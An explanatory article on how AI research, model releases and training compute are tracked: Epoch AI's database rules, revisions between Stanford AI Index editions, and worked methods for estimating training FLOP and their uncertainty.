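# How AI research, capabilities, computing power and use are measured and tracked over time

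## What is tracked, and how an event becomes a trend line

Trend data on artificial intelligence (AI) track yearly changes in how many papers researchers publish, how much computing power developers use to build new systems, how well those systems do on tests, and how many people and firms use them. Research groups, universities, consultancies, government bodies and AI companies each collect some of this data, but no organisation collects all of it. Many of the numbers are estimates, because the companies that build the largest systems publish little about them.

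### The basic terms

A model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. It contains a large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, developers run the model on huge quantities of text, images or other material, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Models vary widely in size. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the yearly compilation of AI data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), puts Olmo 3.1 Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, at about 32 billion parameters and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 3 trillion.

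A FLOP is one floating point operation, a single arithmetic step by a computer. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of steps per second. Epoch AI, a research group whose data many others reuse, estimates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, training a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) would take them about 400 million years. At the same rate, training Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about two billion years.

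A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers long used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a simple gauge of the pace of progress, according to *Upgrading AI Measurement for the 21st Century* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Current benchmarks are much harder. On a 2025 mathematics competition for American high-school students, Grok 4 scored 92.7% and Olmo 3 scored 78.1%, according to figures Stanford HAI took from the testing company Artificial Analysis and the Allen Institute. The models' scores differ far less than their sizes, which is one reason to track parameters, compute and scores separately.

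### From one release to a trend line

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025. Its path into the public record began with what the company chose to disclose, which was a set of public statements that Epoch AI calls "often vague". Other developers disclose less. For several of the most resource-intensive recent models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no parameter count, no dataset size and no training time. The error that enters here is easy to overlook, since a missing record leaves no mark on a chart. The line for reported parameter counts has stayed near one trillion for three years, and Stanford HAI warns that it probably understates real growth, because the missing points include some of the biggest models.

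A curator, meaning whoever maintains a collection, then writes down what the developer disclosed and estimates the rest. For Grok 4, Epoch AI started from known details of the training of its predecessor, Grok 3, and assumed a factor by which xAI had scaled up. That gave 246 million H100-hours, an H100-hour being one Nvidia H100 chip at work for one hour. The remaining figures come from multiplication:

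- Electricity: each chip draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplied by 2.03 for the other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three quarters because average draw runs below the peak. The result is 310 gigawatt-hours.
- Emissions: the data centre ran on natural gas, at 0.49 kilograms of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour, which makes about 154,000 tons.
- Cost: at a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, about $490 million.

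If the first number is wrong, all three results are wrong in proportion. The cost is therefore more uncertain than the narrow range of rental prices suggests, and Epoch AI itself attaches "significant uncertainty" to the chip-hours. Even careful estimates can differ widely. Stanford HAI puts the emissions from training Grok 4 at 72,816 tons, a figure given to five digits but less than half of Epoch AI's.

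Next, someone combines many such records into a series. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The uncertainty compounds, so over three years fourfold growth multiplies compute by 64 and sixfold growth multiplies it by 216. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest that Epoch AI knew of. At fivefold growth, a much larger one should have appeared by then. It probably did, but its developer did not publish enough for anyone to add it to the series.

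A trend line also depends on what is counted, so a new definition can change it even when nothing in the world has changed. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 covers only the final training run. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models, so starting to include that work would make the trend line jump. Changes in coverage have a similar but smaller effect. In Stanford HAI's chart of the world's AI computing capacity, the data for Nvidia and Google begin in 2022 and those for other chip designers in 2024, so some of the later rise may come from counting more companies.

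A data series can change even when its definition stays the same, because curators keep adding old records. When first issued in April, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the first chapter of the 2026 Index, counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. "Notable" is Epoch AI's label for models that meet its criteria of importance. The original count used Epoch AI's database as of 12 February, while the current version uses the database as of 22 April and counts 59, 35 and 8. The additions also reversed the trend in the chapter's chart of notable models by type of access. The original chart showed a fall from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, and the current one shows a rise from 98 to 102. The chart omits models that Epoch AI has not classified by access, so the chart alone doesn't show whether total releases rose or fell, but the chapter's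 text still reports fewer releases in 2025 than in 2024.

In the last step, summaries and news stories reuse the figure. Stanford HAI's summary of the Index compares the 72,816 tons to the yearly emissions of 17,000 cars. Quartz, a business news site, compares them to the lifetime emissions of roughly 1,000 cars. Both keep the word "estimated" and all five digits, but neither gives a range. Corrections spread less widely than the original figures. In the April version of the chapter, the water that OpenAI's GPT-4o uses in a year of answering queries might exceed the drinking needs of 12 million people. The current version gives 1.2 million, but anyone who quoted the April version is still passing on the tenfold error. The smaller number is clearly right, because the Index's upper estimate of 1.6 million kilolitres a year would give 12 million people only about a third of a litre each per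 day.

### The main kinds of collection

The collections differ in what a single record represents, which may be a model, a chip, a paper, a test score or a survey answer. They also differ in how directly the organization keeping the records can observe what it measures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents outside estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use. Microsoft, by contrast, publishes its own measure of the share of working-age adults who use AI. Our World in Data, a site that republishes statistics with notes on method, includes Microsoft's measure.

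| Kind of collection | Example | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Model database | Notable AI models | Epoch AI |
| Chip and compute estimates | AI Chip Sales, Owners and Users explorers | Epoch AI |
| Papers, patents and code | Counts of AI projects on GitHub | GitHub |
| Company and investment records | Profiles of over 8 million companies | Quid, a data firm |
| Benchmark record | Model scores on competition mathematics | Artificial Analysis |
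| Survey of use | "The State of AI" survey of businesses | McKinsey & Company |
| Company usage data | AI diffusion estimates | Microsoft |
| Compilation | AI Index | Stanford HAI |

The rows are not entirely separate. The AI Index relies on Quid for its investment figures, and Quid takes its data from Capital IQ and Crunchbase, so readers of the Index get the data third-hand. Quid identifies AI companies by searching for terms such as "machine learning".

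### The AI Index and the 2019 workshop

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. The study began at Stanford in December 2014 as a periodic assessment of the field and its effects on society, meant to run for a century, and issued its first report in September 2016 (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*). Its leaders soon wanted more frequent figures. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham conceived an index and assembled a steering committee. AI100 provided the first funding, and Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao also contributed.

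The first edition came out in 2017 with at least 18 measures, among them published papers, course enrolments, start-ups, job openings, search terms and media mentions. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* likened it to gross domestic product and the S&P 500. The comparison was generous, because GDP adds up one quantity under agreed accounting rules, while the Index listed separate measures with no common unit. Shoham described it more modestly, saying that people were "flying blind" in discussions of AI and that the Index would give them some facts to argue from.

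The Index mostly gathers data its partners hold, so the choice of partners affects what it shows. AI Index (2018) acknowledged that the 2017 edition was "heavily skewed towards North American activities", which the editors attributed to a shortage of partners elsewhere. That first edition drew on Elsevier, Indeed, Monster, Crunchbase and several Google teams, among others. In 2026 Stanford HAI thanked Epoch AI, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, Quid, Zeki and McKinsey for data. No name is on both lists, although Crunchbase's data still come in through Quid. Following a topic across all nine editions therefore requires checking whether its supplier changed. The steering committee is mostly academic, with some members from Anthropic, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

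On 30 October 2019 the Index held a workshop at Stanford for more than 150 specialists, from statisticians to human rights researchers. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, distilled over 40 presentations into six challenges:

1. Defining AI. Without an agreed boundary, figures for research, investment and jobs do not match from one organisation to the next. Perrault gave an example in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020): AI is a small share of the cost of building a self-driving car, so it is unclear how much of the investment in such cars to count.
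2. Measuring technical progress. Researchers compare algorithms on public datasets, and long work on one dataset can yield systems that do well on it and poorly elsewhere. Researchers also abandon easy tests for harder ones, which cuts long series short.
3. Using and improving bibliometric data, the records of publications and citations. These can show which countries, institutions and groups of people contribute to the field, but only with a settled definition of AI and reliable automatic analysis of authors' names.
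4. Measuring economic impact, above all on jobs, but also on growth and well-being. Skills, software and data are intangible, and nobody has a full list of the organisations that use AI.
5. Measuring societal impact, including sustainable development and risks to diversity, human rights and security. Few structured data show where anyone applies AI to social problems.
6. Measuring the risks and threats of systems already in use, such as fake news, deepfake videos, surveillance and autonomous weapons.

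The problem of abandoned tests has since grown worse. Stanford HAI reports that models went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks. A test that stops being useful so quickly yields only a short data series. The economist Susan Athey, who opened the workshop, raised a difficulty that applies to the whole list. The outcomes that matter may take ten years to appear, so researchers need short-term measures that predict them, but pushing up a short-term measure can sometimes harm the long-term outcome.

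### Who uses the data

Governments and the people who lobby them want the figures for decisions about funding and regulation. Perrault pointed out in the Stanford HAI interview that people seeking more public money have reason to pick numbers that show underinvestment, while others can pick numbers that show heavy spending and great effect. Some governments also measure AI themselves, and some proposals would have them do much more. In the United States, NIST is responsible for this work, and its AI centre finds that many current evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured.

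Forecasters extend trend lines into the future. Epoch AI, for instance, infers from its estimates of chip ownership and use that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so the leading companies can still grow by taking a larger share. Once they can no longer do that, their growth would depend on how much compute the world produces. Keeping up the present pace would then require an even faster build-out, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. An error in the underlying estimates would change the projected date of any slowdown.

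Journalists and international bodies mostly get the data from compilations such as the Stanford AI Index. *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, from the United Nations University's computing centre, calls the Index the most comprehensive independent picture of the field. Stanford HAI is more guarded in the 2026 edition, where it lists the data infrastructure needed to track AI's impact among the things "struggling to match the pace of the technology itself", alongside evaluation methods and the rules for governing AI. It also reports that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Of the 102 notable models it counted for 2025, developers released 81 without the training code and made that code open source for four.

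## Deciding which AI models enter a database

The AI Index takes all its counts of notable models from Epoch AI's database. In late November 2026 the database held 3,731 models, and Epoch AI had marked 1,128 (about 30%) as notable. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts well over two million, so Epoch AI leaves out far more models than it records.

### From search to entry

Epoch AI built the older part of the database from literature reviews, histories of the field, highly cited conference papers and other researchers' lists. To find new releases, it runs an automated Google search every week, and its staff add models they notice in the news, company announcements or benchmark results. Outsiders can also suggest models. The *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual, describes how a reviewer checks each outside entry for missing fields and implausible values, and mentions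 payments to people who point out missing systems.

A candidate must then meet the three conditions in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. Reliable documents must show that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, the model must have a component that learns, and someone must have trained it. Two works by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, illustrate these conditions. In the early 1950s he built SNARC (the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator), one of the first neural learning machines. SNARC has no paper of its own, but the database includes it because other sources confirm that it existed. Minsky's doctoral thesis on the theory of such machines is historically important, but it is excluded because it reports no trained model.

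Epoch AI marks an entry as notable if it meets any one of six criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance;
- historical significance equivalent to these;
- notability at least as great, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

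State-of-the-art performance takes the most work to establish. Epoch AI requires good reason to believe that the model was the best at the time for a task of genuine interest. The usual evidence is a top score on a recognised benchmark. Epoch AI recognises a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a peer-reviewed publication in which it is a key result. Staff can also accept other evidence. For example, the developers of GraphCast, a weather model, compared it with rival systems on a weather database that is not a standalone benchmark, and Epoch AI found the comparison convincing.

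Staff can also use their discretion to include a model that gives the best performance for its price on an important task, even if a more expensive model does better. Some discretion is hard to avoid, since a rigid rule would shut out GraphCast, but it means another team could apply the same rules and get a somewhat different count. Other cases are easy. *Scaling scaling laws with board games* used small models to study how performance grows with size. It has few citations and did not attempt a record, so it meets none of the criteria.

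Developers often release a model in several sizes or versions. Epoch AI prefers to list the one that used the most compute, and adds others if they are notable in their own right. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted distinct training runs, so it treated DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek produced R1 by training V3 further. It found 70 notable models for 2023, while the AI Index had taken 105 for the same year from the same database about two months earlier. Differences in how they treated versions presumably explain much of the gap.

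### Where the coverage is thin

On 13 June 2026, Epoch AI's database held 3,545 models. Epoch AI considers its coverage most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 language models and 536 vision models. It calls its coverage for 2010 to 2018 fair, with 131 language models and 152 vision models. Another 215 entries date from before 2010, and most of them came from textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search. The steep rise in the number of listed models over the decades is therefore partly due to Epoch AI searching less thoroughly for older models.

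Epoch AI's own research projects have also shaped which models enter its database. Its *Data on AI Models* (2025) explains that the full database includes models that staff came across while studying other questions, such as AI for biology. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a University of Calgary student report, profiled a copy of the database from about March 2026. Biology was the second most common field label, with 375 models, behind language with 1,415 and ahead of vision with 270. These counts don't show that developers worldwide make more biology models than vision models.

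Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent new models to its database within days and major ones within two weeks, but lesser models can take months. In the copy that Malik examined, the full list had 520 models from 2023, 946 from 2024 and 538 from 2025. Most of the 43% drop in 2025 is probably due to this delay, although Epoch AI may also have searched harder for models from 2024. The world's output of models is very unlikely to have fallen that much. According to AI World (2025), the first million models on Hugging Face took more than 1,000 days to accumulate, while the second million, reached in 2025, took only 335.

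A second delay arises because a model may not be recognized as notable until long after its release. Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that citation counts refresh automatically every month for papers listed in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and that staff keep adding older models they now consider notable. A university model may need years to collect 5,000 citations, while a company's flagship usually qualifies on the day of release through its cost or its scores. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* showed no notable academic models for 2024, but cautioned in a footnote that there might be some Epoch AI had not identified.

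Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 87 models from industry and one from academia for 2025. Industry dominates because few universities can pay for large training runs. Its share of more than 90% is probably somewhat too high, though, because the models were counted before most academic work could qualify for inclusion.

Even large models can be left off the list of notable models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP in training, and it classed only 156 of them as notable.

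### Thresholds that move

Between May 2025 and June 2026, Epoch AI raised the number of citations a paper needs to count as highly cited from 1,000 to 5,000. The change does not appear in the three updates in its *Changelog*, the latest from July 2025, and the database's main page still listed 1,000 in late November 2026.

A higher citation threshold should mainly remove older models, since few recent papers have reached even 1,000 citations. The AI Index shows this pattern between its 2025 and 2026 editions. The count for 2018 fell from 51 to 37, and the combined count for 2016 to 2020 fell from 285 to 259, while the combined count for 2021 to 2024 rose from 327 to 386. New additions cannot lower a count, so some models must have lost their notable status or dropped out for another reason. The new threshold is the most likely cause, though neither organisation says so. The revisions make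 growth look much faster, with the yearly count doubling from 2018 to 2023 in the 2025 edition and more than tripling in the 2026 edition.

The cost threshold is designed to rise with the highest training cost on record. That record was about $388 million in Malik's copy, which put the threshold near $3.9 million, or about 1% of the record. A $2 million training run would have qualified when the record was below $200 million, but it would not qualify now. Tying the threshold to the record keeps routine models from filling the list as spending grows, but it also means that the amount of money or compute that makes a model "notable" changes over time. The criterion is also hard to apply, since Epoch AI has a cost estimate for only 225 of its 3,731 models.

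The definition of a frontier model has also changed. In July 2026 Epoch AI described frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when released, but by late November it said the top five. That change should have removed many models, yet Malik's copy of the database had 137 frontier models and the November version had 138. Epoch AI may have corrected the description without relabelling the models.

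### Why editions disagree about the same year

Stanford HAI takes a new copy of the database each year, after Epoch AI has filled gaps in the data for past years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counted 38 models for 2022, but two editions later the count for that year was 86. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave the first count for 2023, which was 89, and that count has also grown in each later edition shown here.

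| Year of release | First count | Of these, US / China | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 | 16 / 3 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 89 | 61 / 15 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 40 / 15 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | 95 | 50 / 30 | – | 95 |

Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries counts twice in the country figures. In the 2024 edition, the chart of ten countries for 2023 adds up to 109 models, but the chart by sector adds up to 89, so at least 20 of the country entries are repeats. The United States is credited with 61 models, which is 69% of the 89 models but 56% of the 109 country entries, and either figure could be quoted as the American share.

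Models from multinational companies are also hard to assign to a single country. The 2026 edition lists only one notable model from the United Kingdom for 2025, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The count presumably treats most of DeepMind's models as American.

Malik found that the raw file repeats a country for each organisation involved, so 199 models carried the label "United States of America" twice. An analyst who splits the country field without removing the repeats will count those models twice for the United States.

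### Did notable releases fall in 2025?

The 2026 edition, as first issued, reported a fall in notable models from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025. The previous edition also reported a fall, from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. Stanford HAI suggested at the time that larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches might be responsible. A year later, the database held more models, and the counts had risen to 119 for 2023 and 98 for 2024, which reduced the fall from 42% to 18%.

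Lag could easily account for all of the newer decline. The count for 2025 was taken only six weeks after the year ended, while Epoch AI had had an extra year to find models from 2024. First counts are fairer to compare, and they rose 56%, from 61 for 2024 to 95 for 2025, even though Stanford HAI took the later snapshot about five weeks earlier in the year. One edition after its first count, the 2023 figure had grown from 89 to 105, and the 2024 figure from 61 to 98. If the 2025 figure grows by the same proportion as the 2023 figure, it will reach about 112, and if it grows like the 2024 figure, about 153. Epoch AI may now find models faster, which would make the revision smaller, but four more models would be enough to turn the fall into a rise.

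China's count for 2024 also appears to have been revised upward. Stanford HAI writes that releases declined in all major geographic areas in 2025, when China had 30. If so, the revised Chinese count for 2024 must be above 30, more than twice the 15 in the first count. Stanford HAI had cautioned in 2025 that Epoch AI might overlook models from countries that receive less coverage.

The effect of the criteria is harder to judge because they can bias the comparison in opposite directions. Models from 2024 have had longer to collect citations, which favours 2024. Raising the citation threshold to 5,000 weakens that advantage, which probably makes 2025 look better by comparison. The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive training run to date, so if that cost rose in 2025, it was harder for mid-sized models to qualify that year. Epoch AI records which criteria each notable model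 met, so an analyst could recount both years under one fixed rule.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the fall. The database misses models that companies keep secret for internal use, but it misses them every year, so they would explain a fall only if companies had hidden more in 2025 than in 2024. No public data show whether they did. Withholding technical details matters less for this count, because a prominent model can still qualify through its users or its test scores. It matters more for the smaller set of models whose training compute Epoch AI can estimate. In May 2025 Epoch AI observed that the yearly number of notable models in that set had fallen slightly since 2021, and attributed this mostly to "a data coverage issue". As evidence that models are added late, it cited a copy of the database from a year before, in which the decline in notable models began even earlier, whereas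 a real decline would have begun in the same year in both copies.

The drop from 2023 to 2024 may be at least partly real, since it still appears after a year of additions to the database, and Stanford HAI's point about larger training runs is a plausible explanation for it. But the data give no good reason to believe that releases fell in 2025.

Forecasts depend on how such dips are interpreted. In the same work, Epoch AI projected how many notable models with compute estimates would appear in 2030. Its median scenario continued the 18% annual growth since 2010, which gave 162 models. For the high scenario, it assumed that the decline since 2021 was entirely due to lag and used the 25% annual growth from before the decline, which gave 310. A straight-line trend, which adds only three or four models a year, gave 68.

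### Lists built in other ways

Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford project, tracks foundation models, which developers train on vast datasets for many uses. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 72 new foundation models in 2022 and 149 in 2023. The number of notable models rose much less between those years, by 22% according to the 2025 edition of the AI Index and by 31% according to the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI notes that Ecosystem Graphs may miss models from South Korea and China.

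Hugging Face comes closer to counting everything that people upload. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) puts the number of public model repositories at 2.43 million in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August. Models don't have to be important to be counted, so the total includes every altered copy of an existing model. Hugging Face (2026) reports that more than 113,000 of the models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, and that about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. The rise therefore shows that more people are adapting and sharing models, but it is weak evidence of how many important new models appear.

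The two kinds of list can give opposite impressions of the same company. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, but the AI Index lists only one notable Baidu model for 2025. OpenAI leads the AI Index's list for that year with 19 models, but most of them will never appear in Hugging Face's total because nobody outside the company can download them.

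## Estimating the computing power used to train a model

Epoch AI tries to record the training compute of each model in its database. If the developer has published the number, Epoch AI copies it. Otherwise, it estimates the number from the hardware, the model's design or the model's test scores. The *Estimation* section of its documentation gives a formula and an example for most of these calculations. Epoch AI prefers to work from the design where it can, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about how much of the chips' capacity was used.

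### From the hardware

The hardware formula has four terms:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because the chips are idle much of the time until data arrives from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30% to 50% for large training runs.

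Its example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020. The developers reported about 2,500 V100-days for the largest version, the V100 being an older Nvidia chip than the H100. They did not give the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits, since a large company trained the model in 2020, and in that format a V100 has a peak speed of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s. With an assumed utilisation of 0.3, and 86,400 seconds in a day, the calculation is:

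2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At a utilisation of 0.5, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²², so a wrong guess about utilisation within the usual range causes a limited error. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger one, because a chip's peak speed can differ several-fold between formats.

Epoch AI has to rely more on assumptions when developers disclose less about how they trained a model. If Google doesn't state the hardware it used for a model, Epoch AI may assume it was that year's generation of Google's own TPU chips. Sometimes the only information available is the training cost. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, Epoch AI used a cloud provider's prices to work out how much chip time the known training cost would buy.

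### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Engineers call this the forward pass. In training, a backward pass follows, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, and it costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

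training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If developers train a model on the same data several times, each repetition counts toward the total. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses this method to estimate the training computation for GPT-3 and several earlier models. It leaves out attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the others in the text, because attention typically made up less than 10% of the total for those models.

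*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives a formula that shows when that shortcut fails. A layer that represents each token by h numbers and processes sequences of s tokens needs 24h² + 4sh FLOP per token for its forward pass. The layer has about 12h² parameters, so the 24h² is the usual two FLOP per parameter. The 4sh is the attention that the shortcut leaves out, and it increases the count by a fraction s/(6h). If h is 12,000, this adds about 3% for sequences of 2,000 tokens but about 140% for sequences of 100,000 tokens, in which case the shortcut gives less than half the true count.

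The Megatron-LM paper estimates training compute by multiplying the operations in the forward pass by four, while Epoch AI multiplies them by three. The higher figure includes a second forward pass, which the training software runs to avoid keeping every intermediate result in memory. The chips carry out these extra operations, but they add nothing to what the model learns. Two estimates for the same run can therefore differ by a third without either being wrong.

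### Four answers for one model

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The paper documents the design unusually well, which makes it a good test of the methods. The larger of the two main versions was a translation model with 213 million parameters. Its training ran for 300,000 steps, each on about 25,000 tokens of source text and 25,000 tokens of translation.

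Epoch AI uses this model to show how to count layer by layer. The model has six encoder layers, which read the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which write the translation. Each encoder–decoder pair contains three attention blocks and two feed-forward blocks, and each token is a list of 1,024 numbers. For one token, the forward pass costs:

- 2.6 × 10⁶ FLOP in each attention block;
- 2 × 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ FLOP in each feed-forward block;
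- 6 × (3 × 2.6 × 10⁶ + 2 × 1.7 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁸ FLOP in all six pairs together;
- 2 × 1,024 × 30,000 ≈ 6.1 × 10⁷ FLOP in the last layer, which picks the next token from a vocabulary that Epoch AI rounds to 30,000.

The sum is 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP. Multiplying it by three to include the backward pass, by 25,000 tokens per step and by 300,000 steps gives about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The short formula uses only the number of parameters and the number of tokens. With 25,000 × 300,000 = 7.5 billion tokens, it gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This token count leaves out the source text, which would double it. Source tokens pass only through the encoder and translated tokens only through the decoder, so each token is processed with roughly half of the parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* accounts for this in T5, another encoder–decoder model, by using three FLOP per parameter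 per token instead of six.

The two counts should agree closely, because attention requires very little computation on sentences of about 20 tokens. The 37% gap seems to come from an error in Epoch AI's example. An attention block has 16 heads, which work in parallel, and the example assumes that each head receives only 64 numbers per token. Each head actually receives all 1,024 numbers and reduces them to 64. After this correction, an attention block requires about 8.5 × 10⁶ FLOP and the total rises to 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

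Epoch AI's example also includes a check, but it misses the error because a second error offsets the first. Adding up the parameters in the same way gives about 210 million, close to the published 213 million. The undersized attention blocks leave out about 53 million parameters, but the example also counts the model's vocabulary table three times, when the developers used a single shared table, and this adds back almost exactly as many.

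The developers made their own estimate from the hardware. They used eight Nvidia P100 chips for 3.5 days and assumed each performed 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which gives a total of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Calculation for the larger 2017 Transformer | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Layer by layer, as in Epoch AI's example | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Layer by layer, with the attention input corrected | 9.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
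| Chips × time × speed, from the developers | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The highest figure is 3.3 times the lowest. Most of the difference probably comes from utilisation. The developers called 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s a "sustained" speed, but the operation counts imply that the chips averaged only about 40% of it, which is normal for a training run. The difference hardly matters for a single model, but it matters more in a long series. A curator who used such hardware figures for early models and operation counts for later ones would add a false drop to the trend, by a factor of two or three.

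### Working back from test scores

Where developers publish neither the hardware nor the number of parameters and tokens, Epoch AI has sometimes inferred training compute from benchmark scores. It gathers models whose compute and scores are both known, and for each benchmark it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens near the top. In its simplest form the curve is:

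score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

Here C is training compute, m is the value of log C at which the score reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness of the curve. Solving for log C gives log C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score)), so any score between 0 and 1 yields an estimate of compute. Epoch AI does this for every benchmark on which the model has a score and takes the median of the estimates.

To test this method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, one or several at a time, and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, the estimate was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the true value was 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the true value was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

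The DeepSeek error points to the method's main weakness: it assumes that every model's developers got as much performance from each FLOP as the reference models' developers did. If they got more, the method overestimates the model's compute. To limit this problem, Epoch AI kept only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way, because developers' methods had improved by the time of its release and the estimate would have been too high. It excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 because they raise their scores by doing more computation while answering.

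The curve can also give too low a figure if a developer uses a lot of computing power to train a model that scores poorly for its size. Epoch AI inferred 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose release was "widely seen as disappointing", according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer.

Another difficulty is that high scores provide almost no information about how much compute went into a model, because the curve is nearly flat there. Moving from 98% to 99% shifts the estimate of log C about 18 times as far as moving from 50% to 51%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, lists scores in this range, with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

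Epoch AI warns against using benchmark-based compute estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores. It derives these estimates from a curve that already links the two, so each new point falls on or near that curve regardless of how much compute the developer used. Including many such points would make the relationship look tighter than it is. It would also hide improvements in method, because a model that scored higher through better training would appear to have used more compute. Epoch AI records the method behind each estimate, so users can filter out the benchmark-based ones.

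### The confidence grades

Epoch AI gives its records one of three grades. Each grade corresponds to a 90% interval, so the true value should fall outside the interval for about one record in ten. Our World in Data reproduces the definitions, with some examples, in the notes to its interactive chart *Notable AI models*.

| Grade | Within a factor of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | A developer reports using 30,000 H100 chips for 45 days |
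| Likely | 10 | MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, number format not stated |
| Speculative | 31 | GPT-4, for which the hardware and training time come from second-hand reports |

The factors apply both above and below the estimate, so the top of a Speculative interval is nearly a thousand times the bottom. For MedBERT, the missing number format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. An estimate can still get the top grade when utilisation is unknown, because utilisation is usually 30% to 50% and assuming a value in that range adds little error.

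The grades are rough classes and don't give an interval worked out for each model. In mid-2025 Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A factor of 31 either way gives a range from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. The bottom is less compute than the smallest Llama 3 model used and the top is more than Grok 4 used, and neither is believable for a leading model of 2023. Each grade covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain. A model with well-documented compute can therefore have a poor grade because its dataset size is unknown.

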